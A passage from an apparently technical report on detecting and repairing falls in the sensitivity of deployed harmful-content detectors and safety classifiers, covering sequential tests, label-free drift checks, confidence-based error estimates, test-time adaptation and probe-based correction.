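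| What B finds | Known types | New type | Flagged by A | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types equally well | 92 of 460 | 108 of 540 | 120 | 60% |
| Mostly what A also finds | 184 of 460 | 16 of 540 | 180 | 90% |
| Mostly what A misses | 40 of 460 | 160 of 540 | 86 | 43% |

In the second row, A and B both miss most of the new type, so the operator can learn little from the 90% estimate about the loss they want to find. Two classifiers trained on similar examples could easily have this problem.

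User reports can have the opposite problem. If the service blocks every message it flags, the only harmful messages recipients can report are the ones it missed, so the estimated sensitivity will be zero. Channel B has to receive the traffic before the detector acts on it.

Epidemiologists have found dependence hard to avoid or rule out. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, on whooping cough, found that all its data sources depended on one another and had to model the links between each pair. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which compares Norwegian registers, quotes the warning that nobody can test the assumption of independence directly. With a third source, researchers can estimate how much the other two overlap for reasons other than chance. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology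 of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, but found only one study in its review that had used three. If there are only two channels and they probably tend to miss the same cases, it is safer to treat the estimate as an upper limit on sensitivity.

### Why weekly tests need a correction

An operator who measures sensitivity every week also has to decide when a low result justifies an alarm. A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when sensitivity has not changed. If the operator runs one on fresh data every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

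Testing more often increases the chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied checks on language models that grade other models' output. A test at the 5% level on a rolling window of recent grades, repeated after every new grade, raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams where nothing had changed. Li describes this repeated testing as standard industry practice.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is an older way to check repeatedly. It adds up evidence from week to week but never lets the total fall below zero. Suppose the operator wants to notice when the detector starts to miss 16 of 200 seeds a week (92% sensitivity) instead of 10. Let Xₜ be the number missed in week t. A suitable chart is

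Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − 13),

where 13 is halfway between the two rates, with an alarm when C reaches 8.

| Week | Seeds missed | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 17 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 (alarm) |

No single week reached the earlier rule's threshold of 18 misses, but three slightly bad weeks in a row were enough to trigger this chart's alarm. While sensitivity stays at 95%, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 300 weeks on average. But to set the alarm level, an operator has to know how the counts vary when nothing is wrong. Li calibrated a related chart, Page–Hinkley, on 60 streams without drift. It kept false alarms low but detected a subtle change in the grading model in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on another.

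### Betting against the detector

Betting tests need no such calibration. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the detector is missing more seeds than it should. Let xₜ be 1 if the detector misses seed t and 0 if it catches it, and let m be the miss rate the operator will tolerate. The gambler's wealth is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ · [1 + λₜ(xₜ − m)],

where λₜ is the size of the bet, chosen before the result is known. If the true miss rate is m or lower, the gambler can't expect to make money whatever the bets. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that W ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ, however often the operator looks. With an alarm at 100 dollars, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

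If m is 5% and λ is about 1.05, the gambler's wealth doubles with every missed seed and shrinks by about 5% with every caught one. At a true miss rate of 10%, the gambler typically needs about 220 seeds to reach 100 dollars, which is just over a week's supply.

A fixed bet is slow to reveal a fall in sensitivity if the detector has worked well for a long time. After a year at 95%, the gambler has lost almost everything, and it would then take about 43 weeks at 90% to raise an alarm. A CUSUM chart avoids this because its score cannot fall below zero. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) describe a similar remedy for betting tests, in which a new test starts at every step and an alarm is raised as soon as any test raises one. This gives a weaker guarantee, since a false alarm will eventually occur, though on average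 not before 1/δ steps. To keep false alarms at least 100 weeks apart on average with 200 seeds a week, the operator would have to set δ to 1/20,000, and would then notice a fall to 90% after about two and a half weeks.

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their main test to ignore harmless changes in the data. It compares a lower confidence bound on the current error rate with an upper bound on the original one, and warns only when the first exceeds the second by more than a tolerance the operator has chosen. To track sensitivity, an operator can apply the test to true cases alone and count each miss as an error. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones and tested for a rise of 10 percentage points in its error rate. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits horizontally or vertically did consistent harm,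 though it looks the mildest to a human.

The test needs true labels, though they can arrive late. Its tolerance also has to allow for uncertainty about the original error rate, which added about 2.5 points in a simulation with 1,000 original examples. If the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a recent rise in error after a long good period will take time to show.

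### When the labels are wrong

All of these methods except seeding depend on someone correctly identifying true cases, and small errors can greatly distort the estimate when true cases are rare. Suppose reviewers on the messaging service wrongly call one harmless message in a thousand harmful. In an audit of 10,000 unflagged messages, they will report about 10 misses that aren't real. If the detector's true sensitivity is 95%, the audit will contain only about 0.5 real misses, and estimated sensitivity will be about 48%. If true sensitivity is 60%, there will be about 4 real misses, and the estimate will be about 30%.

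Reviewers distort the estimate much less when they overlook harmful messages than when they label harmless ones as harmful. Reviewers who catch only 90% of the detector's misses in the sample would estimate sensitivity at 62% instead of 60%. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about estimating prevalence, and they tune their labelling instructions mainly to avoid false positives.

A standard correction exists, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language models used as judges. If p is the share of items the judge calls positive, r its sensitivity and f its false positive rate, the true share is

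θ = (p − f)/(r − f).

In the audit, p is about 0.14% and f is 0.1%, so the correct answer of 0.04% is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the operator estimates f from another 10,000 harmless messages, the estimate will typically be off by 0.03 percentage points, almost as much as the 0.04% itself. It is easier to have an expert recheck every reported miss, since there are only about 14.

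*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if human experts make labeling errors, a model judge calibrated on their labels will appear to have the wrong error rates. The paper's correction works only if the human and the model make mistakes independently.

The labeller can also drift, and the operator may mistake that for drift in the detector. Pinterest labels its daily samples with a language model, which costs over 90% less than human review. Dobi and colleagues warn that providers update such models, and report that the share of violations caught varied by more than ten percentage points between models. Pinterest therefore uses a fixed model version where it can, and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. When prevalence jumps, staff relabel the same items and have experts check those that most influence the estimate.

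Li's method separates the two explanations automatically. The operator sets aside a fixed set of human-labeled items and has the current judge grade them repeatedly, mixed in with new items. If the judge's grades on the fixed items move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed. Li ran a betting test on this gap and replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. With 200 fixed items and one regrading for every five new items, the test detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 new items. With 50 fixed items and one regrading for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. If the policy changes, the operator has to update the human labels on the fixed items.

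Airport screeners detect a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, and human reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged messages to find four harmful ones face much the same problem. To measure how much the reviewers miss, the operator can mix 100 known harmful messages into these messages. If the reviewers catch 80, they are probably also finding about 80% of the harmful messages the detector missed, so the operator can estimate the total by dividing the number of those they report by 0.8. The planted messages also make harmful content less rare, which may help the reviewers stay alert.

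## Can a fall be detected without labelled data?

A fall in sensitivity can sometimes be detected without labelled data, but only by assuming something about how the data have changed, and unlabelled data can't confirm that assumption. Label-free drift checks are still attractive because they cost almost nothing per item and can run continuously. Some compare recent data with data from a time when the detector worked well. Others estimate the detector's error rate from its confidence.

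### Comparing recent data with old data

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance compares two sets of scores. For any value x, let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores at or below x, and F_new(x) the same share among recent scores. The distance is the largest gap between the two:

D = maxₓ |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|.

Suppose the reference scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the recent ones are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Four of the five reference scores are at or below 0.4, but only two of the five recent ones are, so the gap between the two proportions is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. This is the largest gap at any score, so D is 0.4. With only five scores in each set, a gap this large could easily arise by chance. With 100 in each, chance alone would produce a D above about 0.19 only 5% of the time.

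The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each item inside a model. It needs a measure of how similar two embeddings are, usually

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if the distance between them is large compared with σ. With m reference embeddings x and n recent embeddings y,

MMD² = 1/(m(m − 1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

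MMD² is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the recent set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. As a small example, suppose each embedding had only one coordinate instead of the hundreds or thousands that real embeddings have. If the reference embeddings are 0 and 1, the recent ones are 2 and 3, and σ is 1, the average similarity is 0.607 within each set and 0.222 between them, so MMD² is about 0.77. MMD² would average zero if both sets came from the same distribution.

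If scammers adopt a new wording that the detector scores like ordinary messages, the KS distance will hardly change. The embeddings may still look unusual, so MMD is more likely to detect it. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of detecting shift and got the best results from two-sample tests like these, run after a pretrained classifier had reduced the data's dimensions.

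### A trial on four safety classifiers

Leong ran a KS check on four safety classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models fine-tuned to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each run fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts and then 300 items from one of five other sources. The check compared the first 100 or 200 scores with the latest 100 or 200. Leong set the alarm threshold using streams of harmless prompts, and paired every run with a control stream in which nothing changed. Leong ran each combination 20 times, for 800 runs in total.

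A run counted as a success only if the check raised its alarm after the change and raised none on the control stream. The check succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). It eventually raised an alarm in every changed stream, and the other 106 runs failed because an alarm came too early or on the control stream. In the corrected version of the paper, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

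| What followed the harmless prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28 | 35 | 70 | 86 |
| Harmful prompts in Singlish | 32 | 33 | 94 | 83 |
| Harmful passages in long harmless texts | 25 | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| Public jailbreak prompts | 24 | 25 | 42 | 28 |
| Harmful prompts with a suffix meant to fool a classifier | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

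The table gives the average number of prompts between the change and the alarm, for both windows together.

As Leong stresses, these results do not show that the check can detect a loss of sensitivity. The streams went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which a classifier that works well scores higher, and the check detected that change in the mix. It would have done so even if the classifier had perfect sensitivity, but might not have if the classifier scored harmful prompts like harmless ones.

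This matters for the slowest detection, which was for Llama Guard on Singlish prompts. Leong suggests, without having tested it, that such surface changes have little effect on the classifier's scores. But Llama Guard may also have scored many of the Singlish prompts as harmless, in which case the alarm took longest for the prompts on which the classifier was least sensitive.

The check also responds to harmless changes. In the long-text condition, the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left 200 of the 300 with nothing harmful in them, but the check still raised alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included general chat, computer code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% of streams to 23.4%. Creative writing contributed most. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. If an operator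 treated each week as one stream, these three rates would mean about two, twelve and one false alarms a year, respectively.

Small changes are harder to detect. In Leong's simulations, the KS check reached an 80% detection rate only when about 20% of the stream had changed. A CUSUM chart of the scores reached the same rate when 4% had changed, after about 930 prompts, but its false alarm rate on mixed traffic was close to 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two. The size of the reference set also matters. When 30% of the stream changed gradually, the KS check detected 4 of 10 changes with 100 reference scores and all 10 with 500.

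Leong tested MMD separately on 120 streams, and it detected the change in every one as soon as a full window of changed prompts was available. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), by contrast, MMD detected no drift at any of four sizes, while the KS check's detection rate rose from 30% at the smallest size to 90% at the largest. An operator should therefore test both methods on changes made to its own data before relying on either.

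### Rare cases barely change the scores

On the messaging service, the new type of harmful message accounts for 540 messages in a million. With the same bell curves as before, the KS distance between the scores of all messages before and after this type spread is about 0.0004. But the scores from two separate weeks, with a million messages each, can easily differ by 0.0019 through chance alone. A distance of 0.0004 would stand out only if each set had about 24 million messages, which is nearly half a year of traffic, and much else would change in that time.

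The check is more useful where true cases are common. Suppose authors use a model to rewrite 40% of the abstracts a journal receives. Half of these authors then switch to a new model, and sensitivity on their abstracts falls from 95.4% to 3.8%, as with Muse-Glimmer. The KS distance would be at least 0.18. With 1,000 abstracts in each set, chance would rarely produce more than 0.06, so the check would alert the journal. But the scores would look much the same if sensitivity had not changed and the share of rewritten abstracts had fallen from 40% to about 21%.

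### Estimating the error rate from confidence

The second family of methods tries to estimate how often the detector is wrong. One of the best known is average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced. It has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled examples and measure its error rate.
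2. Choose a confidence level t such that the same share of those examples falls below it.
3. On new, unlabelled data, take the share of items with confidence below t as the error rate.

If c is the confidence of a verdict, the method chooses t so that

P_ref(c < t) = P_ref(wrong verdict),

and then estimates the new error rate as P_new(c < t).

The items below t don't have to be the ones the classifier got wrong. ATC only assumes that the two groups stay equal in number. Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. It misses 10 and wrongly flags 40, and 50 of its verdicts have a confidence below 0.80, so t is 0.80. Later, 30 of the harmful messages it used to catch confidently give way to a new type, which it misses:

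| | Sensitivity | Wrong verdicts | Confidence below 0.80 | Estimated error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 90% | 50 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| New type, missed with confidence 0.60 | 60% | 80 | 80 | 8% | 8% |
| New type, missed with confidence 0.99 | 60% | 80 | 50 | 5% | 8% |

ATC works perfectly if the classifier is unsure about the new type, but it detects nothing if the classifier is confident. Classifiers can make confident errors, as the toxicity classifier did in Sahoo and colleagues' drift experiment.

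Garg and colleagues compared ATC with simpler methods on a range of image and text benchmarks. One simpler method uses the classifier's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. Another trains a second copy of the classifier with different random settings and uses the share of items on which the two copies disagree as an estimate of the error rate. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after calibration on the original data.

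| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row, but its errors were largest for new kinds. In those tests, a classifier might learn a category of animal from some species and then have to recognize other species in that category, much as a detector has to recognize a new type of harmful message. With an error of 11 or 18 points, an operator can't tell whether sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 85%.

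Overall accuracy is also the wrong quantity when true cases are rare. On the messaging service, the fall in sensitivity from 95% to 60% raises the overall error rate only from 1.00% to 1.04%, because false flags greatly outnumber misses. To estimate sensitivity itself, the operator needs a probability pᵢ that each item i is a true case. The estimate is then

Ŝ = Σ_flagged pᵢ / Σ_all pᵢ,

the expected number of true cases among the flags divided by the expected number among all items. But if the detector gives each of the 378 missed messages of the new type a probability of one in a thousand, together they add only about 0.4 to the expected number of misses.

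*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that calibrates confidence separately for each class, which makes its estimates less sensitive to changes in how common each class is. Its developers designed it mainly for medical images taken under varying conditions, and they recommend it as an aid to safe deployment, not a guarantee. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) argues that confidence-based methods underestimate the true error rate because they ignore the difference between the detector's verdicts and the true labels. The paper's own method measures how far the class proportions in the detector's outputs have moved from those in the training data. This method was more accurate on radar recordings, but the paper acknowledges that errors may be impossible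 to identify if they leave the proportions unchanged. On the messaging service, for example, extra false flags could hide a rise in misses.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. A label-free method receives only the items and the classifier's outputs. If two situations produce the same items but different true labels, the method must give the same estimate for both, so at least one estimate is wrong.

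Take a simple detector that flags every message with a link. In a labelled sample of 2,000 messages, 200 are harmful. Links appear in 160 of the harmful messages and 240 of the 1,800 harmless ones, so sensitivity is 80%. Later, in an unlabelled sample of the same size, the number of messages with links has risen from 400 to 600. The operator can explain this in at least three ways:

| Assumption | Harmful messages | Caught | Sensitivity | Wrong verdicts |
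|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message with a link is as likely to be harmful as before (covariate shift) | 275 | 240 | 87% | 395 |
| Harmful messages are as likely to have a link as before, and so are harmless ones (label shift) | 500 | 400 | 80% | 300 |
| A new scam uses no links, and more harmless messages have them | 400 | 160 | 40% | 680 |

All three fit the unlabelled data exactly, so any good reason to prefer one has to come from outside the data. For example, the operator may know that a newsletter has just started using the service.

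*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which the operator can use under covariate shift. The method gives labelled examples more weight if items like them have become more common, then measures performance on the weighted examples. In the first row, each example with a link gets a weight of 1.5. The method fails if none of the labelled examples resemble the new type. The weights can also be hard to estimate. When Leong tried to estimate them from embeddings, for three of the four safety classifiers almost all the weights ended up at the minimum the software allowed.

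Under label shift, S and f stay the same, so the operator can use an estimator such as the one Lipton and colleagues proposed. For a detector with two classes, it applies the same correction to the flag rate R as for a judge's errors:

π = (R − f)/(S − f).

After the new type has spread on the messaging service, the estimator gives about 627 harmful messages a week instead of the true 1,000. It takes S as fixed, so it cannot reveal a fall in sensitivity. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) develops a way to detect changes in class proportions as the data arrive. An operator who expects seasonal swings in prevalence could use such a method to keep precision estimates up to date.

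### Disagreement between detectors

Two detectors trained differently may fail on different items, so a rise in disagreement between them can indicate that sensitivity has fallen. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to detect data shifts that make a model worse, while ignoring harmless ones. This requires models to disagree more on data that cause errors than on familiar data, which holds only under certain assumptions about the shift.

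Suppose the messaging service runs a second detector, B, which also has a false positive rate of 1%. B catches 95% of the known types and 70% of the new one, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. The number of messages that B flags and the first detector doesn't rises from about 9,940 a week before the new type spreads to about 10,180 afterwards, which is easy to overlook. But reviewers who label 1,000 of these messages will find about five that the first detector wrongly passed before the spread and 28 after. A random audit of 10,000 messages finds only four such misses after the fall.

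Disagreement is therefore more useful for choosing what to label than for estimating sensitivity. If B had caught none of the new-type messages that the first detector missed, reviewers would have found about two misses in 1,000 labels, fewer than before sensitivity fell. Two copies of the same classifier are especially likely to miss the same inputs, which may be why their disagreement was a poor guide to new kinds of image.

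### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the need for labels from Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which compares a model's recent error rate with its original one. They trained a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. Using labelled data, they chose a cut-off for predicted error that picked out many of the items with large errors and few of the others. They then tracked the share of new items above the cut-off and raised an alarm when it had risen by more than chance could explain.

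The method guarantees a limit on false alarms if items that only look error-prone don't become more common, but it has no similar guarantee for missed harmful shifts. In tests with artificial shifts, it detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Another test used US census data and applied models trained to predict income in one state in 2014 to other states and later years. The method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts in this test, but just 2% of its alarms were false. Some of the missed shifts may have been trivial, because any rise in error counted as harmful.

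The artificial shifts were also easier to detect than a new type would be. Amoukou and colleagues removed most examples of certain groups from the first model's training data, then let those groups return. They describe removing the examples only from that data, so the second model had probably seen labelled errors from the same groups. No labelled errors would exist for a scam that nobody had seen before.

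*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines two tests. The main test ranks each new item against labelled examples by how badly the model's prediction fits the true label. If nothing has changed, every position in the ranking is equally likely. A betting test accumulates evidence that some positions have become more common. The other test uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, the system reweights the labelled examples to resemble the new data and continues the main test.

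Prinster and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with a hypothetical model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age:

| Input test | Main test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | More young adults, whose risk is easy to predict |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Patients much older than those in the training data |
| Detects no change | Alarm | A new strain that is especially severe in children |

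In experiments on three datasets, WATCH's main test took on average 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 537, 603 and 803. Both tests limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. On images, WATCH raised an alarm for severe brightening but not for slight brightening, whereas an ordinary version of the test raised one even when the brightening was slight. Prinster and colleagues later added a condition missing from their main theorem, and they say the practical version of WATCH meets it.

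But the main test needs true labels, and only the input test can run without them. An operator without labels can therefore learn that the inputs have changed, but not which of the first two rows applies, and would miss the change in the third row.

### When to pay for labels

An alarm from a label-free check shows that the data or scores have changed by more than the threshold allows. Before ordering a full audit, the operator can label some of the items responsible, such as those in the range of scores that has grown most or those whose embeddings are far from any reference item. Suppose 5,000 messages a week are unlike anything in the reference set and include the 378 misses of the new type. Reviewers who label 200 of these messages will find about 15 misses. If they instead find only short stories, the operator can add some to the reference set and reset the threshold.

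When true cases are common and a check has detected realistic changes in trials, the absence of an alarm is some evidence that sensitivity has held up. It is hardly any evidence on a service where one message in a thousand is harmful. Such a service has to label a random sample regularly, even if the checks have raised no alarm for a long time.

Some events, such as an update to the monitored model or a change in the rules, call for new labels straight away. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes an example in which some labels change while the inputs stay exactly the same, so no check of the inputs or scores could detect the change. The messaging service's wider harassment rule was this kind of change, but the operator knew its date in advance and could have had messages labelled under the new rule before it took effect.

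## How can lost sensitivity be restored?

The right repair depends on why sensitivity fell. Lowering the threshold takes little work, but it helps only if the detector still gives true cases higher scores than harmless items. Retraining can make a detector recognize cases it has started to miss, but someone must first find and label examples of them.

| Response, cheapest first | New labels | When it works |
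|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | About a hundred recent true cases | The scores have shifted but still separate the two groups |
| Adapt to unlabelled data | None | True cases are common in the new data and resemble one another |
| Correct the verdicts with a small added model | A few hundred | The detector's activations still contain the information |
| Retrain | Often a thousand or more | The new true cases differ from harmless items in ways a model can learn |
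| Withdraw the detector | None | No repair makes its flags worth acting on |

### Moving the threshold

Suppose again that the scores of harmless and harmful messages follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. At release the averages are 3.97 apart and the threshold is 2.33 above the harmless average, which gives a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In general, if the averages are a distance d′ apart, an operator who wants a sensitivity S has to accept a false positive rate of

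f = Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − d′),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

If both curves drop by one unit, the distance between them stays the same, and the operator can restore the original performance by lowering the threshold by one unit. If only the harmful messages score lower, and sensitivity falls to 60%, the distance shrinks to 2.58. Restoring 95% sensitivity then requires a false positive rate of Φ(1.645 − 2.579), or about 17.5%.

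| | Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | False flags per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 2.33 | 95% | 1% | 9,990 |
| Both curves drop by one unit | 2.33 | 74% | 0.04% | 440 |
| Same, threshold lowered | 1.33 | 95% | 1% | 9,990 |
| Only harmful messages score lower | 2.33 | 60% | 1% | 9,990 |
| Same, threshold lowered | 0.93 | 95% | 17.5% | 175,000 |

At 30 seconds a flag, reviewers would need almost 1,500 hours a week instead of about 90, and only one flag in 185 would be correct. The operator could restore sensitivity to 80% with about 41,000 false flags a week, but raising it from there to 95% would add another 134,000, which account for most of the review time.

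Even this calculation is optimistic for the messaging service, because it spreads the loss over all harmful messages. In the running example, the detector still catches the known types but misses most of the new one. Restoring the lost sensitivity would require lowering the threshold until the detector caught about 91% of the new type, which would raise the false positive rate to about 32%.

A new threshold can't restore lost separation because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If a harmful message scores lower than a harmless one, no threshold will flag the first and pass the second. Recalibration in the wider sense of converting scores into more accurate probabilities has the same limit, since the usual methods also keep the scores in order. At the water treatment plant, recalibration brought false flags back under control but did not restore detection.

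To choose a threshold for a given sensitivity, the operator needs recent true cases, including some the old threshold missed. With 100 such cases, a threshold that catches 95 of them will typically have a true sensitivity within about two points of 95%. Harmless items alone are enough to set the false positive rate, but not to estimate sensitivity.

### Adapting without new labels

Test-time adaptation updates a detector using the unlabelled items it has to classify. Ren and colleagues applied it to detecting AI-written text. They reasoned that because many people use the same few language models, a batch of recent texts will contain many AI texts that resemble one another, even if a detector couldn't identify any of them individually.

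Their main method needs a collection of text known to be human and an unlabelled batch of recent text:

1. Train a classifier to tell the known human text from the batch.
2. Estimate what share of the batch is human.
3. Set aside that share of the batch, choosing the texts that look most human, and retrain with the rest as examples of AI text.

The classifier repeats the last two steps several times. It can't learn to separate the human texts in the batch from the known human texts, because they are of the same kind, so what it learns to recognize is the AI text. Put as an optimization problem, the method minimizes

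P_batch(classified as human), subject to P_human(classified as human) = 1.

Ren and colleagues prove that any solution separates human from AI text perfectly if some classifier in the family can do so and the human text in the batch is the same kind as the known human text.

In one experiment, five language models rewrote scientific abstracts, and detectors judged the results sentence by sentence. Ordinary detectors almost always caught more than 89% of the sentences from the model they were trained on. But a detector trained on sentences from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of those from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Adapted detectors, which had seen unlabelled sentences from the new model, did about as well as detectors trained on labelled ones, and sometimes better.

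They also used RAID, a benchmark with more than six million human and AI texts, to change one thing at a time:

| Training data | Test data | AUC, ordinary detector | AUC, adapted detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Recipes | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Reddit posts | Reviews | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Scientific abstracts | News | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Text by GPT-2 | Text by a Llama chat model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Model always picks the likeliest token | Model picks tokens at random by probability | 0.97 | 0.96 |

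When the kind of writing changed, both detectors caught most of the AI text, and the adapted one did better mainly because it raised fewer false flags. Adaptation raised sensitivity by 18 points when the test text came from models set to avoid repeating themselves. The last row shows that an adapted detector can do slightly worse than an ordinary one that already handled the change.

AI text made up at least half of the unlabelled data in these experiments. A journal or university might receive batches with a similar share, but at the messaging service only one message in a thousand is harmful. This week's messages would therefore differ from older harmless ones almost entirely in harmless ways, such as news topics and new slang, and the classifier would probably learn to flag those.

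The method also assumes that the known human text still resembles what people write. Verified human text from after 2022 is hard to obtain, so Ren and colleagues simulated the problem with abstracts from before language models were common. An ordinary detector trained on 2010 data wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020. They then reversed the method, using newly generated AI text as the known class and letting the classifier learn human writing from the batch. This version flagged 9.8% of human sentences from 2010 and 10.2% from 2020.

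The reversed version controls the effect of drift in human writing, but it was worse than the ordinary detector at catching AI text, so an operator who adopted it to stop a rise in false flags could lose sensitivity. A false positive rate of 10% would also be far too high for accusing individual authors, although these detectors judged single sentences, which is harder than judging whole abstracts.

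### Leaving uncertain items to people

A detector that can't adapt might still be able to flag uncertain cases for human review. Leong tested a version of this using conformal prediction, which gives each item a set of plausible labels instead of a single label.

For each labelled calibration example, the method measures how poorly the classifier's prediction fits the true label. This misfit is one minus the probability the classifier gives that label. The method then chooses a cutoff q so that about 90% of the calibration examples have a misfit of at most q. For a new item, it forms a set of every label whose misfit is at most q. Suppose the classifier gives a message a 0.7 probability of being harmful, so the misfit is 0.3 for "harmful" and 0.7 for "harmless". If q is 0.4, the set contains only "harmful" and the system flags the message. If q is 0.75, the set contains both labels, and if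 q is 0.2, it is empty. The system abstains in both cases.

Coverage is the share of items whose set contains the true label. It should be about 90% as long as new items resemble the calibration examples, but it can fall when they don't. The standard remedy is to reweight the calibration examples to resemble the new data, and Leong tried this on the same four safety classifiers as the KS check. For paraphrased harmful prompts, it helped only one of them:

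| Classifier | Coverage before the change | After, without reweighting | After, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

To estimate the weights, Leong trained a simple classifier to tell old embeddings from new ones. It separated them perfectly for Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Every old example therefore looked unlike the new data and received the minimum weight of 0.1, and reweighting has almost no effect when all the weights are equal.

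A classifier can separate old data from new perfectly even when the data have changed little. In a control test, Leong randomly divided unchanged Text-Moderation embeddings into 300 "old" and 200 "new" ones. The simple classifier labeled 94% of them correctly in training but did no better than chance on embeddings it had not seen. With 768 numbers per embedding and only 500 examples, it could find a dividing line between almost any two groups.

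Principal component analysis reduces each embedding to the directions in which the data vary most. When Leong kept only 32 dimensions, coverage on public jailbreak prompts rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both models. Leong did not repeat this test on paraphrased prompts, where the losses were largest.

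Coverage can rise without a rise in sensitivity, because a prediction set containing both labels counts as correct even though it doesn't classify the example. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained. If it abstained on 5% of the messaging service's traffic, people would have to read 50,000 messages a week. The experiment also mixed a change in wording with a change in labels, because all the calibration examples were harmless and all the later ones were harmful.

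### Repairing with a few hundred labels

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) corrects a safety classifier's verdicts without changing the classifier. It adds two small probes that read the classifier's internal activations and estimate the probability that a verdict is wrong. One probe checks items the classifier labeled safe, and the other checks items it labeled unsafe. If the probe estimates that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

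The probes can help because the classifier is a large language model whose activations contain information that its verdict doesn't use. On three classifiers and two datasets, before any simulated drift, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items the classifier had passed. Their effect on false flags varied. For Llama Guard 3, the share of safe items blocked fell from 4.1% to 2.6% on one dataset and rose from 4.9% to 8.0% on the other.

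To simulate drift, Sandoval and Topcu kept ten categories of harm out of the probes' training data. They then added one category at a time to traffic that Llama Guard 3 was checking, with ten random variations of each, for 100 episodes in total. After an alarm, the system followed a fixed procedure:

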